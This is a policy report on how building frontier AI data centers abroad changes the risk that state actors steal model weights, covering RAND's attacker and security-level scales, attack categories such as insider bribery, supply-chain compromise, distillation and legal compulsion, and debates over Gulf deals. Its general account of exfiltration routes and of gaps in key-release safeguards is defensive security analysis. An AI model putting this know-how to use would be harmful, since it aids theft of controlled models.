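# How Siting AI Data Centers Abroad Changes the Risk of Frontier Model Weight Theft

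## What model weights are, how they are stolen and how protection is graded

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Training one produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which hold the abilities the model has learned. The chips that answer users' questions need the weights constantly, so the weights have to be wherever the chips are. Frontier developers and their partners are now building large AI data centers outside the developers' home countries, most prominently in the Gulf. Some of those sites may come to hold weights that foreign intelligence services would be eager to copy.

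In this report, "abroad" means outside the developer's own country. The developer's country is the home state, and the country where the data center is located is the host state. An American company building in the Gulf is operating abroad, and so is a Chinese company renting chips in Southeast Asia.

### What a thief gets

When someone sends a model a question, the chips turn the text into numbers, multiply those numbers through a long series of matrices, and produce a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers in the matrices. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and a late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the final weights.

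Developers of closed models seldom publish the size of their weight files, but an open model gives a fair idea. The Chinese model *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to Moonshot AI's model card. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. The whole model fits on one portable drive, and copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 21 minutes.

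Making such a file costs vastly more than copying it. RAND (2024), an American research organization whose report on weight theft supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which the thief might infer from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. An amateur would struggle to get the chips, but a government would have little trouble.

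The thief also escapes the developer's control, because anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines. NTIA, a US government agency, observed that this limits what others can monitor when models are openly released. Many safeguards don't help after a theft because they are often in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever has the file can remove the safety training.

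A developer cannot regain control of model weights once they are out. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. As for theft by an outside attacker, rather than a leak, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented instance as of December 2025. I don't find that very reassuring, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

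### Know-how and imitation

Exfiltration is getting a copy of protected data out of the place where its owner holds it. Weights suit both exfiltration and defenses against it because they form one large object in a few known places. A competitor can also take two other valuable things, and a data center's location affects them differently.

Thieves can also steal algorithmic know-how, the training methods and design tricks that make models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's earlier work to this kind of secret and found it much harder to contain. It is found in code, documents and people's heads, and it can leak in a conversation. Some of the most valuable ideas are also among the shortest; Thiergart spoke of secrets that come to "a couple lines of code." A stolen weight file gives the thief a working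 model immediately, while a stolen method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, though it can then improve every model they train.

Moving a data center abroad therefore moves the weights more than the know-how, since most researchers stay where they are. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, and a developer that trains abroad probably has to send training code there too.

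A rival can also imitate a model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the replies, which is known as distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published an advisory on distillation with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The weights stay in the data center during distillation, and the questions can be sent from anywhere.

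### RAND's scales

Most discussion of weight security now uses two five-step scales, one for attackers and one for defenses. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) built both mainly from expert judgment for the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*. They interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six people who worked on information security in government, six prominent figures in the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialists in insider threats.

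With their help, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. A vector made the list if the team found evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public.

The team then sorted attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each class.

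| Attacker class and matching security level | Who it covers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 / SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 / SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee who already has access |
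| OC4 / SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5 / SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

A site at SL3 can probably stop a well-organized criminal group or a disgruntled employee. A site at SL4 can probably stop most of the routine operations of a leading intelligence service, the kind that a top state can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations that such a state cares about most, and its definition is more cautious, requiring that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. Costs rise steeply with each level. The benchmark for SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four, and SL5 has eight.

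In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve with the means then available. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. SL5 is therefore a goal with a rough set of measures for reaching it, not a certification that a system is secure.

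A cross-industry group has since begun to turn the goal into a standard. In a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the top attacker in nearly the same terms as RAND, as the equivalent of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They are mainly concerned with developers whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, and they want those developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers research secrets and model inputs and outputs as well as weights. Its controls include a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network for the weights and the few systems that use them directly.

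Researchers and AI developers outside RAND also use its terms. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents its detection scheme as a way to move from SL3 to SL4. The scheme is meant to increase the time a covert theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety policy that uses RAND's OC3 class to explain how much security a dangerous model needs.

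The companies' own security levels are harder to determine. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. That was one informed person's estimate, and it is now a year and a half old. If it was roughly right, a foreign site at that time should be compared with a domestic site well short of SL5.

### Reading the scores

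The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, unless the vector targets a particular defense, in which case that defense is assumed to be in place. Success means getting a useful step closer to the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. Social engineering, or tricking employees, scores 5 for OC3 attackers, but that does not mean a criminal gang has a more than 80 percent chance of stealing a frontier model.

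The scores are also out of date, and they probably understate what attackers can do now. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and everything specific to AI. They did not mark the search for zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about), and they gave amateurs a score of 1 for it. Thiergart said in her talk that within a year someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, and models have improved a great deal since.

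### Five things "abroad" can mean

RAND's scales grade attackers and defenses without reference to a map. To use them on a foreign site one has to say what is foreign about it, and at least five things can vary separately:

- Who owns the site. The owner usually chooses the builder and much of the equipment, and can sell to someone else.
- Who operates it. The operator runs the building and often the machines from day to day, and may be neither the developer nor the owner.
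- Who staffs it. This covers guards, electricians and cleaners as well as engineers, and it matters where their families live.
- Whose law applies. Courts and agencies with jurisdiction can order a company to open a door or hand over a record.
- Whose territory surrounds it. Police and soldiers can reach the gate, and power lines and cables run on past the fence.

A state's legal authority usually matches its territory, but not always. A home state's export rules can bind its companies overseas, and a host state can sign away some of its ordinary rights of entry, though it still has the soldiers to enter by force.

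Two hypothetical cases show how much foreign sites can differ. In the first, an American developer owns and runs a campus in a country that is a close military ally. The developer flies in vetted American staff for every job on the campus, and the host government has agreed by treaty to enter only with American consent. Only the surrounding territory and part of the law are foreign.

In the second, the same developer rents two halls in a building that belongs to the host state's investment fund. A local company operates the building and hires the technicians, other tenants share it (this is called colocation), and the host's courts and security services have their usual powers. All five are foreign in this case. Either site could be called an "overseas data center", but a defender would have to plan for quite different attackers at each.

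The reverse is also possible. A European developer can use a campus in its own country whose owner, and perhaps operator, is foreign. Someone who checks only which country the building is in will miss this.

### The nine categories of attack

The table lists RAND's categories with one example from each. The last column is this report's preliminary sorting, based on reasoning from the five variables. RAND did not score attack vectors by location.

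| Category (number of vectors) | Example, with scores for OC3, OC4 and OC5 | Could location change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Finding and using a zero-day: 4, 5, 5 | Hardly |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering: 5, 5, 5 | In part, through local staff accounts |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Obtaining secret material such as keys: 2, 2, 3 | In part, if the operator holds keys |
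| Bypassing the security system (3) | Finding a less protected copy: 3, 5, 5 | In part, if the site adds copies |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Distillation: 2, 2, 3 | Hardly |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps: 2, 4, 5 | Yes |
| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Evading physical access controls: 1, 3, 5 | Yes |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Compromising equipment or services: 4, 5, 5 | Yes |
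| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation: 4, 4, 5 | Yes |

Strong protection in one category does not make up for weak protection in another. Nevo and colleagues stress that each category can be a separate path to the weights, so excellent software security does not stop a bribed technician. A foreign site that matches a domestic one in eight categories but falls short in the ninth is less secure.

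The rows marked "yes" also contain most of the vectors that separate states from other attackers. RAND's published scores give nine vectors a 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and a higher score for OC4 or OC5 (the report's own text counts eight). Seven of the nine are in the rows marked "yes": reading leaked signals such as radio emissions, evading physical access controls, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-in, military takeover, planting a job candidate, and pressuring the organization itself. The scores for states mostly assume a foreign service working in secret, and RAND warns that defense is harder where a state uses its powers on its own soil.

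The experts gave "very varied responses" on those same four categories but largely agreed on the ordinary digital attacks at the top of the table. They also agreed much more about what criminals can do than about what states can do. The published scores are rough averages, so a 3 in the lower half of the table may combine the views of several experts who considered an attack routine and several who considered it nearly impossible.

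## The main views on keeping frontier weights abroad

RAND's experts agreed least about the attacks that depend most on location, so it isn't surprising that people disagree about where to keep frontier weights. There are three broad views, though few people hold any of them in pure form. The home-state view is that the most capable weights should stay in the developer's own country, or at most go to its closest allies. The selective view is that governments and developers should decide which work can go to which country, and on what conditions. The operator view is that the company running a site and the site's design matter more than the country it is in.

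Most of the debate is American, and most of it is about the Gulf. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build very large AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced plans for a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026.

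### Keep the most capable weights at home

"Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put that question in June 2024 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. The argument behind it has five steps:

1. Companies plan data centers years ahead, so a site they order for a chatbot may end up running a model of great military value.
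2. The weights have to be where the chips are.
3. The host government has police, soldiers and courts there, and it can take physical possession of the machines. No foreign state has those advantages against a site in the developer's own country.
4. Some host governments also have close ties to a rival of the home state, and could pass on a copy.
5. Nobody can recall a copy.

On this view, the most capable weights shouldn't go to such countries, however cheap the power.

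Aschenbrenner made most of this argument himself. He complained that people saw the planned sites as ordinary product clusters, when three to five years later they might be running superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said putting the sites in "authoritarian dictatorships" would make the weights much easier to steal, and compared a stolen copy to a copy of the atomic bomb.

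He also described two dangers that don't depend on weight theft. The host could seize the chips. If a quarter of the computing power were in the Gulf and the hosts took it, the remaining advantage would be only three to one, which he didn't think was enough. The ability to seize the chips would also give the host leverage over the developer, even if it never did so.

Weight theft is worse when the thief also seizes the data center. Someone who copies weights over a network still needs chips to run them, but a government that takes over the building may get the weights and the chips together.

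Aschenbrenner was content, though, with clusters in allied democracies. He judged locations by their kind of government rather than by whether they were in the United States.

Others who worry about foreign sites also don't call for keeping everything at home. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote that many new data centers will be outside the West, "where they will be especially vulnerable to attacks." They drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They recommend a security standard for AI data centers, which governments could make a condition of exports, but not a ban on building abroad.

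Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with Aschenbrenner about the stakes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his essay from that January: "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He was referring to the government of China, which develops frontier models itself, unlike a Gulf state that rents out buildings. He then named AI companies as the next tier of risk, partly because they control large data centers. So the quotation supports the claim that it matters a great deal who holds these models, but not any particular claim about where the models should be.

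In Congress, critics of the 2025 Gulf deals mostly asked for conditions rather than for keeping the computing at home. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported in May 2025 that a group of Senate Democrats had called the deals a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls and wanted guardrails against leaks to China and Russia. Republican John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, asked for scrutiny and "verifiable guardrails."

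The most developed recent version of the home-state view extends "home" to a group of allies. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone because its grid is short of capacity, local opposition is growing, and many customers will want computing nearby. They propose spreading construction among democracies such as Canada, Australia and the countries of northern Europe. They would also work with the Gulf states, but not rely on them heavily, because those states have close ties to the Chinese government and are interested in AI for surveillance, and because Iran hit Amazon data centers in the region in March 2026.

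Their financial model also gives a rough idea of what it costs to build at home. For a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data center, a one-year delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the site's lifetime value, and a three-month delay costs $178 million. But they estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE and about 24 months in the United States, so an American company would lose only about two months by building at home.

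A one-year delay would drop the United States from near the top of their ranking of ten countries to fifth. Their figure for the UAE leaves out any delay from the war with Iran, and a 100-megawatt site is too small for frontier training. Companies also go to the Gulf for its money and customers, not just for speed. Still, the numbers weaken the claim that American developers must go abroad.

### Decide case by case

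The Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, stated the selective view in August 2026. In Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the opening paper of a nine-month project, the question is not whether frontier infrastructure should ever go abroad. It is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

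1. Companies already run AI abroad, and some of it has to be there, because distant users want fast answers and many governments want certain data kept in the country.
2. The danger varies a great deal with who operates the site, what kind of work it does, and how closely the host's interests match the home state's.
3. Technical, contractual and diplomatic measures can remove some of the weaknesses.
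4. Data centers are expensive and slow to replace, so a government has to set its conditions before companies build.

Brookings lists four dangers of foreign sites: theft, foreign jurisdiction, long-term dependence on the host, and physical attack. Jurisdiction matters because a host may have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates. Even close allies have their own laws and intelligence services, whose interests don't always match America's, so a site in an allied country isn't necessarily safe. Brookings is most concerned about sites used to develop frontier models, which includes running research experiments as well as training.

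Brookings has so far raised questions without answering them. Someone could accept everything in the first paper and still reject or approve every site in the Gulf. Later papers are to supply a framework for comparing workloads and countries. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, and Google has a large stake in the outcome. The Cipher Brief's interviewees mentioned a $10 billion deal between Google and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

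CSIS had already tried to apply this approach to the UAE. Four CSIS researchers advised the United States to support the Microsoft-led projects there but to be careful about endorsing the country's wider ambitions. G42 was building three data centers for Microsoft with a total of 160 megawatts, all for inference (running finished models to answer users), while its executives spoke of eventually reaching about 5,000 megawatts in the UAE.

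CSIS warned that hosting weights abroad raises the risk of theft, particularly if the data center's security is poor. It also doubted how fully the UAE had separated its AI industry from China's. G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments, but Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund overseen by the same national security adviser. The UAE government paid travel costs for some members of the delegation but did not pay for the writing of the paper, which is not flattering to the UAE.

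Developers have adopted a version of the selective view themselves. In 2025 OpenAI published a short note on security for *OpenAI for Countries*, its program of partnerships with foreign governments. The note opens with three principles, one of which is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. It then makes three commitments:

- Security measures will grow with the abilities of the models. They will include protections built into hardware, cryptography, and defenses against insiders, tampered supplies and physical intrusion.
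- Nobody will get access to OpenAI's information systems, intellectual property or models without the company's direct approval.
- OpenAI will assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some advanced models may carry risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments."

The last commitment matters most for weight theft. OpenAI accepts that a site can be secure enough for one model but not for another, and that its sites abroad may sometimes have to do without its best models. But the note doesn't name a model or a site that would fail the test, and OpenAI, which earns money when the model is deployed, does the testing.

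The commitment on staff access is weaker than it looks. Requiring approval stops an unapproved technician from logging in to systems that hold the weights. It may not cover an electrician who works beside the racks, and it would not stop soldiers sent by a government.

People can also hold the selective view without using democracy as the test. Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that the United States should consider where its interests align with a host country's and where they differ, rather than whether the host is a democracy. She thought adequate guardrails for the Gulf deals would be "very difficult but not impossible," and would require the government to put a lot of resources into enforcing them.

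A G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that he favored an "N-1" policy, under which the United States would keep the newest chips to itself for perhaps six months before exporting them. Developers could do the same with models by sending abroad only weights that are a generation old. They would then not need to judge each site as precisely, because a stolen copy would be worth less. However, a six-month-old model may still be dangerous.

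The main difficulty with this view is choosing a criterion for what can go abroad. A rule that kept training at home but allowed inference abroad would keep only unreleased models and training methods out of the host's reach, because inference also needs the weights.

A rule that allows only inference abroad is hard to police. Aschenbrenner pointed out to Patel that some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), use computers in much the same way as inference, and that companies can later connect sites they built separately. OpenAI proposes deciding which models can be kept abroad, which deals with the problem more directly because a weight file is either at the site or not.

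### Judge the operator and the design

Officials, companies and analysts have each supplied part of the operator view. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Weights in the home state are already exposed to the most capable foreign intelligence services.
2. Hackers and bribed employees can reach a site in any country.
3. The developer's own countrymen run much of the foreign capacity, and home-state law still binds them.
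4. A well-run foreign site can therefore be about as safe as a domestic one.
5. Countries that the home state refuses will buy from its rival instead.

The evidence for the opening premise is strong. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich concluded that the data centers companies are now building are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Their conclusion covers sites in general, not only foreign ones. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might secure a national AI effort, makes a stronger claim: "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP [Chinese Communist Party]-penetrated."

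Aschenbrenner agrees that security at American labs is weak. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that stealing their secrets didn't require a dramatic operation, because one could go to a San Francisco party or look through the office windows. He was referring to research ideas rather than weights. But he concluded that labs should improve security at home and keep the clusters there.

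Poor security at home makes the location of a site less important for now. If a foreign service can already break in over the network, it gains little from a friendly host government. This argument weakens as defenses improve. Once a developer has closed off the network, the remaining routes are mostly physical and human, and the host controls those. The operator view therefore fits an ordinary data center built to keep out criminals much better than one built to keep out the strongest states. Companies will want to use the sites they are building now for years, and the weights in them will probably become more valuable.

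CSIS offers evidence for the claim that foreign sites can match domestic ones. Its researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and its building company, Khazna, built for Microsoft. G42 and Microsoft told them that the site's controls matched normal American commercial standards and included more than 100 controls from a catalog by NIST, the US standards agency. The researchers found nothing to contradict this, but they couldn't verify it.

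They then asked whether commercial standards are sufficient anywhere. In both the United States and the UAE, these standards mostly address privacy and cybercrime rather than a full attack by a state like China. A foreign site can therefore be as secure as a domestic one and still be inadequate.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their total value, and 56 percent of the value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects and 5 percent of the value. The American share may be higher in the UAE. Georgia Adamson, a CSIS researcher, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that US cloud companies would run about 80 percent of the computing capacity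 America was shipping there.

An American operator matters because a state can claim authority over its own companies wherever they work. Richardson and colleagues call this a "jurisdictional hook," and both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data they hold abroad. But the figures are less reassuring about weight security than about legal authority. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals, and found no operator for 36 percent of the value. They also counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided the cloud services there, so a cloud provider that rents halls in someone else's building would count even if the landlord's staff held the keys to the electrical rooms.

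For example, Khazna builds Microsoft's sites in the UAE. As of 2021, G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna and e& owned the other 40 percent. e& is a state-owned Emirati telecoms company that works with both Microsoft and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

American officials have based their case on security agreements and on winning partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the UAE agreement a milestone toward "U.S. AI dominance." David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that security agreements could easily address fears that chips would be diverted, an approach he called "trust-but-verify." Egan said in the same month that she didn't yet know what the security measures were, and Adamson called the details "a bit hazy." The United States issued a rule on exports to the UAE in July 2026.

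Sacks's answer addresses chip smuggling rather than weight theft. An inspector can detect smuggling by counting the racks, but a count would not reveal copied weights because every chip would still be in place.

Companies put more emphasis on competition with China. Microsoft executives told the CSIS researchers that Chinese firms would have taken the UAE business if Microsoft had not, and that American chips could "lock" the country into American technology. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in January 2025 that the race for international influence would probably go to "the fastest first mover." *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the 2025 deals as tying the UAE and Saudi Arabia more closely to American technology and easing power shortages. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, also treats the deals as a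 way to put American companies at the center of both countries' AI plans.

Evidence supports this part of the case. Huawei was a top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in 2024, and an Emirati foreign ministry official told CSIS that China was pressing hard to win the country back. But China may have little to sell. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated China's 2025 AI chip production at 1 to 4 percent of America's and expected a smaller share in 2026. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that they had chosen America because its technology was ahead.

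Chinese developers publish model weights that anyone can download, such as those of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. A host that can't get the best American weights would therefore have a decent substitute, though it would need chips to run it.

Concern that other countries will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei may be a good reason to export chips without being a good reason to export the best weights. The United States could sell the UAE chips, cloud services and last year's models while keeping its most capable weights at home, which would be a much smaller step than refusing a partnership. Research on data center security can't settle how much influence a country would gain or lose.

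### What the host states want

The UAE's government wants AI to provide 20 percent of its economy outside oil by 2031, and it has told Washington that it is willing to make concessions. "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S.," one official told the CSIS researchers. G42 said it had scrapped Chinese hardware that cost up to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed from G42's buildings. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in October 2024 that his side could guarantee the safety and security of the technology in the UAE.

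A country in that position has a strong reason not to steal weights, or at least not to get caught, because it would lose the chips, the models and the updates that keep the models useful. This is a serious objection to the home-state view, which tends to assume that a host able to steal weights will do so.

But motives can change. One strategist in the same government called a complete break with China "anathema," and officials said that their choice of America depended on its technological lead. The UAE also has a record of covert operations. CSIS cites a *Wired* report on years of hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a company it controlled. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter after a 2019 scandal.

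Other governments want data centers on their soil for reasons unrelated to the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list tax revenue, jobs, influence over the rules for AI, and protection against a foreign supplier that might cut them off in a crisis. A government can also inspect, regulate and bargain with a company more easily once the company has invested there. They add that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing might be able to use it as leverage by threatening to take it offline, as oil exporters do with oil.

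Security rules also burden the host. A G42 executive complained to the CSIS researchers that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance," and that customers were leaving for companies with fewer controls. He wanted America to apply the same requirements everywhere, which would protect G42's sales and also make weights in other countries more secure.

Many host countries also distrust the foreign companies that run data centers in their territory. Richardson and colleagues warn governments that a local data center doesn't guarantee sovereignty if a foreign company runs it, since that company may be subject to its own government's laws. Under Emirati law, health data generally can't leave the country, and G42's health company has collected about 700,000 DNA samples. So G42's cloud company encrypts customers' data on the system it built with Microsoft. G42 says foreign governments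 can use their laws to obtain the data but can't read it.

G42 wants to keep secrets on machines that an American company operates, much as an American developer wants to keep its weights secret in a building that the host can enter. Both rely on confidential computing, hardware features that are meant to keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator. The developer's task is probably harder, because the host can also take the machines apart. Some host governments want independence rather than better security. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, said in 2024 that his country was also building its own AI platforms, "something that we control, we own."

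The same arguments apply to developers from other countries, with some changes. A Chinese company that rents chips in Southeast Asia has reason to fear theft by the host government, the data center's owner and American intelligence, but if it publishes its weights, a thief gains only what it hasn't yet released. France and the UAE are planning an AI data center venture of more than $30 billion, with money from the Emirati fund MGX. People who hold the home-state view would not object to a French developer using that campus, while those who hold the operator view would ask who runs it.

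### The questions that divide the views

Most of the disagreement comes down to nine questions about facts.

1. What can a host government do to a site on its soil? The home-state view depends on the premise that police, soldiers and courts give the host a way in that no foreign service has against a domestic site.
2. Can the hardware keep weights secret from whoever holds the building? If it can, physical possession is worth much less than the home-state view assumes. If it can't, the operator view has to explain what good design achieves once the host has the machines.
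3. Do local staff, contractors and neighboring tenants add a danger that vetting can't remove? People who hold the operator view say that insiders are a problem everywhere, which is true but may hide a difference in how many there are and who can put pressure on them.
4. Does it matter who built the data center and its network equipment? The operator view puts its trust in the company running the site, and that company may be unable to find what a builder or supplier has hidden.
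5. Are checkpoints easier to steal when they cross borders and oceans? This tests the operator view's premise that remote attackers can reach weights equally well in any country.
6. How does chip diversion bear on weight theft? The home-state view predicts that a host with ties to a rival will pass things on, and chips that have gone astray would give the rival somewhere to run a stolen model. The question also tests whether "trust-but-verify" inspections, which look for missing chips, do anything for weights.
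7. Are training, serving and storing a model abroad equally risky? The selective view needs them to differ, and to differ enough for someone to write rules about it.
8. Can export rules, contracts and treaties hold a host to its promises? Here the selective view's premise that conditions work is at stake, along with the operator view's premise that home-state law can protect a site on foreign soil.
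9. Can a site abroad reach the highest security levels? The operator view says that a well-run foreign site can be about as safe as a domestic one. If SL5 requires things that only a government on its own territory can provide, the home-state view is right about the most capable models, even if it is too strict about all the others.

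## What a host government can do to a site on its soil

RAND's scores are least useful for the first of those questions. Most of its analysis of states assumes "an attempt by a foreign nation to surreptitiously exfiltrate model weights." RAND cautions that organizations will have "a significantly harder time" than the scores imply if they are based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil.

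The caveat is about where a developer is based, so applying it to a data center abroad is an inference, though a reasonable one. A domestic intelligence service is dangerous because it can send people into a site openly and with legal authority, and a host government can do that at any building on its territory. Democracies have such powers too. RAND's list of attacks includes Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with court approval. The problem also affects developers outside the United States. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia gives the Malaysian government power over its weights while remaining under the power of the Chinese government.

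RAND research fellow Yusuf Mahmood told the AI news site Transformer that developers who build abroad should expect weights to be "significantly harder" to secure. How much harder depends on what the host government does and how the developer handles its encryption keys.

### What the keys protect

A developer can encrypt a weight file so that no one can read it without the key, and keep the key on a server in its home country. When the machines at the foreign site start up, they request the key from that server. The server verifies the machines, ideally with attestation (a cryptographic proof, sent by a chip, of what it is and what software it runs), and then releases the key. The machines decrypt the weights into memory because the chips need the unencrypted numbers to do the arithmetic.

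A working site holds two copies of the weights. The copy on the drives is useless to a thief without the key, but the copy in the memory of the running machines has been decrypted so that the model can run. Confidential computing is supposed to protect the copy in memory, and the next section covers how well it does.

Keeping the keys at home also lets the developer cut off the site if something looks wrong, by refusing to release the key the next time a machine requests it. Refusal doesn't affect machines that already have the key, so the developer would also have to shut those down. It can do that only if it knows something is wrong.

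A host government that cuts the power to a site destroys the readable copy of the weights there, because ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A host that wants the weights therefore has to keep the machines running, although RAND notes that attackers can freeze memory chips to recover what remains.

### Court orders and secret warrants

The easiest thing a host government can do is send a written order to the operator, the developer's local subsidiary, a telecoms company or a single engineer.

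If the encryption keys are kept abroad, an order to the operator gets the host government encrypted drives, floor plans, camera footage and a list of who goes in and out. An order to the subsidiary gets nothing more, provided nobody in the host country can obtain a key on their own authority. This safeguard is easy to get wrong. If a local administrator can log in and request a key, the government only needs to compel that administrator. Requiring two people in the home country to approve each release means the government has to pressure a foreign company, which can refuse and accept the consequences for its local business.

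Legal orders are more useful to a host government as preparation for another action. A warrant can require a guard to open a door and forbid him to tell anyone. This secrecy is a serious problem for the developer, because withholding encryption keys works only if the developer learns of the visit.

Host countries differ in how much of this their law allows and in who can object:

- **The United Kingdom.** Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can serve a "technical capability notice" on a telecommunications operator, a term the act defines broadly. The notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption that it applied itself, and the company may not reveal the notice without permission. A judicial commissioner has to approve it. The act also provides warrants for "equipment interference", meaning hacking, and operators have to help carry them out.
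- **Singapore and Malaysia.** Both countries' criminal procedure laws let police get into computers during an investigation and demand the means of decrypting them. In Singapore the demand for decryption information needs the public prosecutor's authorization, while in Malaysia access to passwords and decryption codes is part of an ordinary search.
- **The UAE and Saudi Arabia.** The wording of the statutes matters less here. Ruling families control the security services in both countries, and a foreign company has little prospect of getting a court to stop them. Saudi Arabia's main domestic security agency has answered directly to the head of government since the king created it in 2017.

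The British case is the most instructive because Britain is about as close an ally as the United States has. In February 2025, after newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to open up encrypted iCloud data, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users. So an allied government may secretly target an American company's encryption. But the order leaked, and Apple could withdraw the product instead of complying. Britain also wrote the Investigatory Powers Act for communications and criminal investigations, and a minister would have trouble persuading a judicial commissioner that copying an American company's model was necessary and proportionate.

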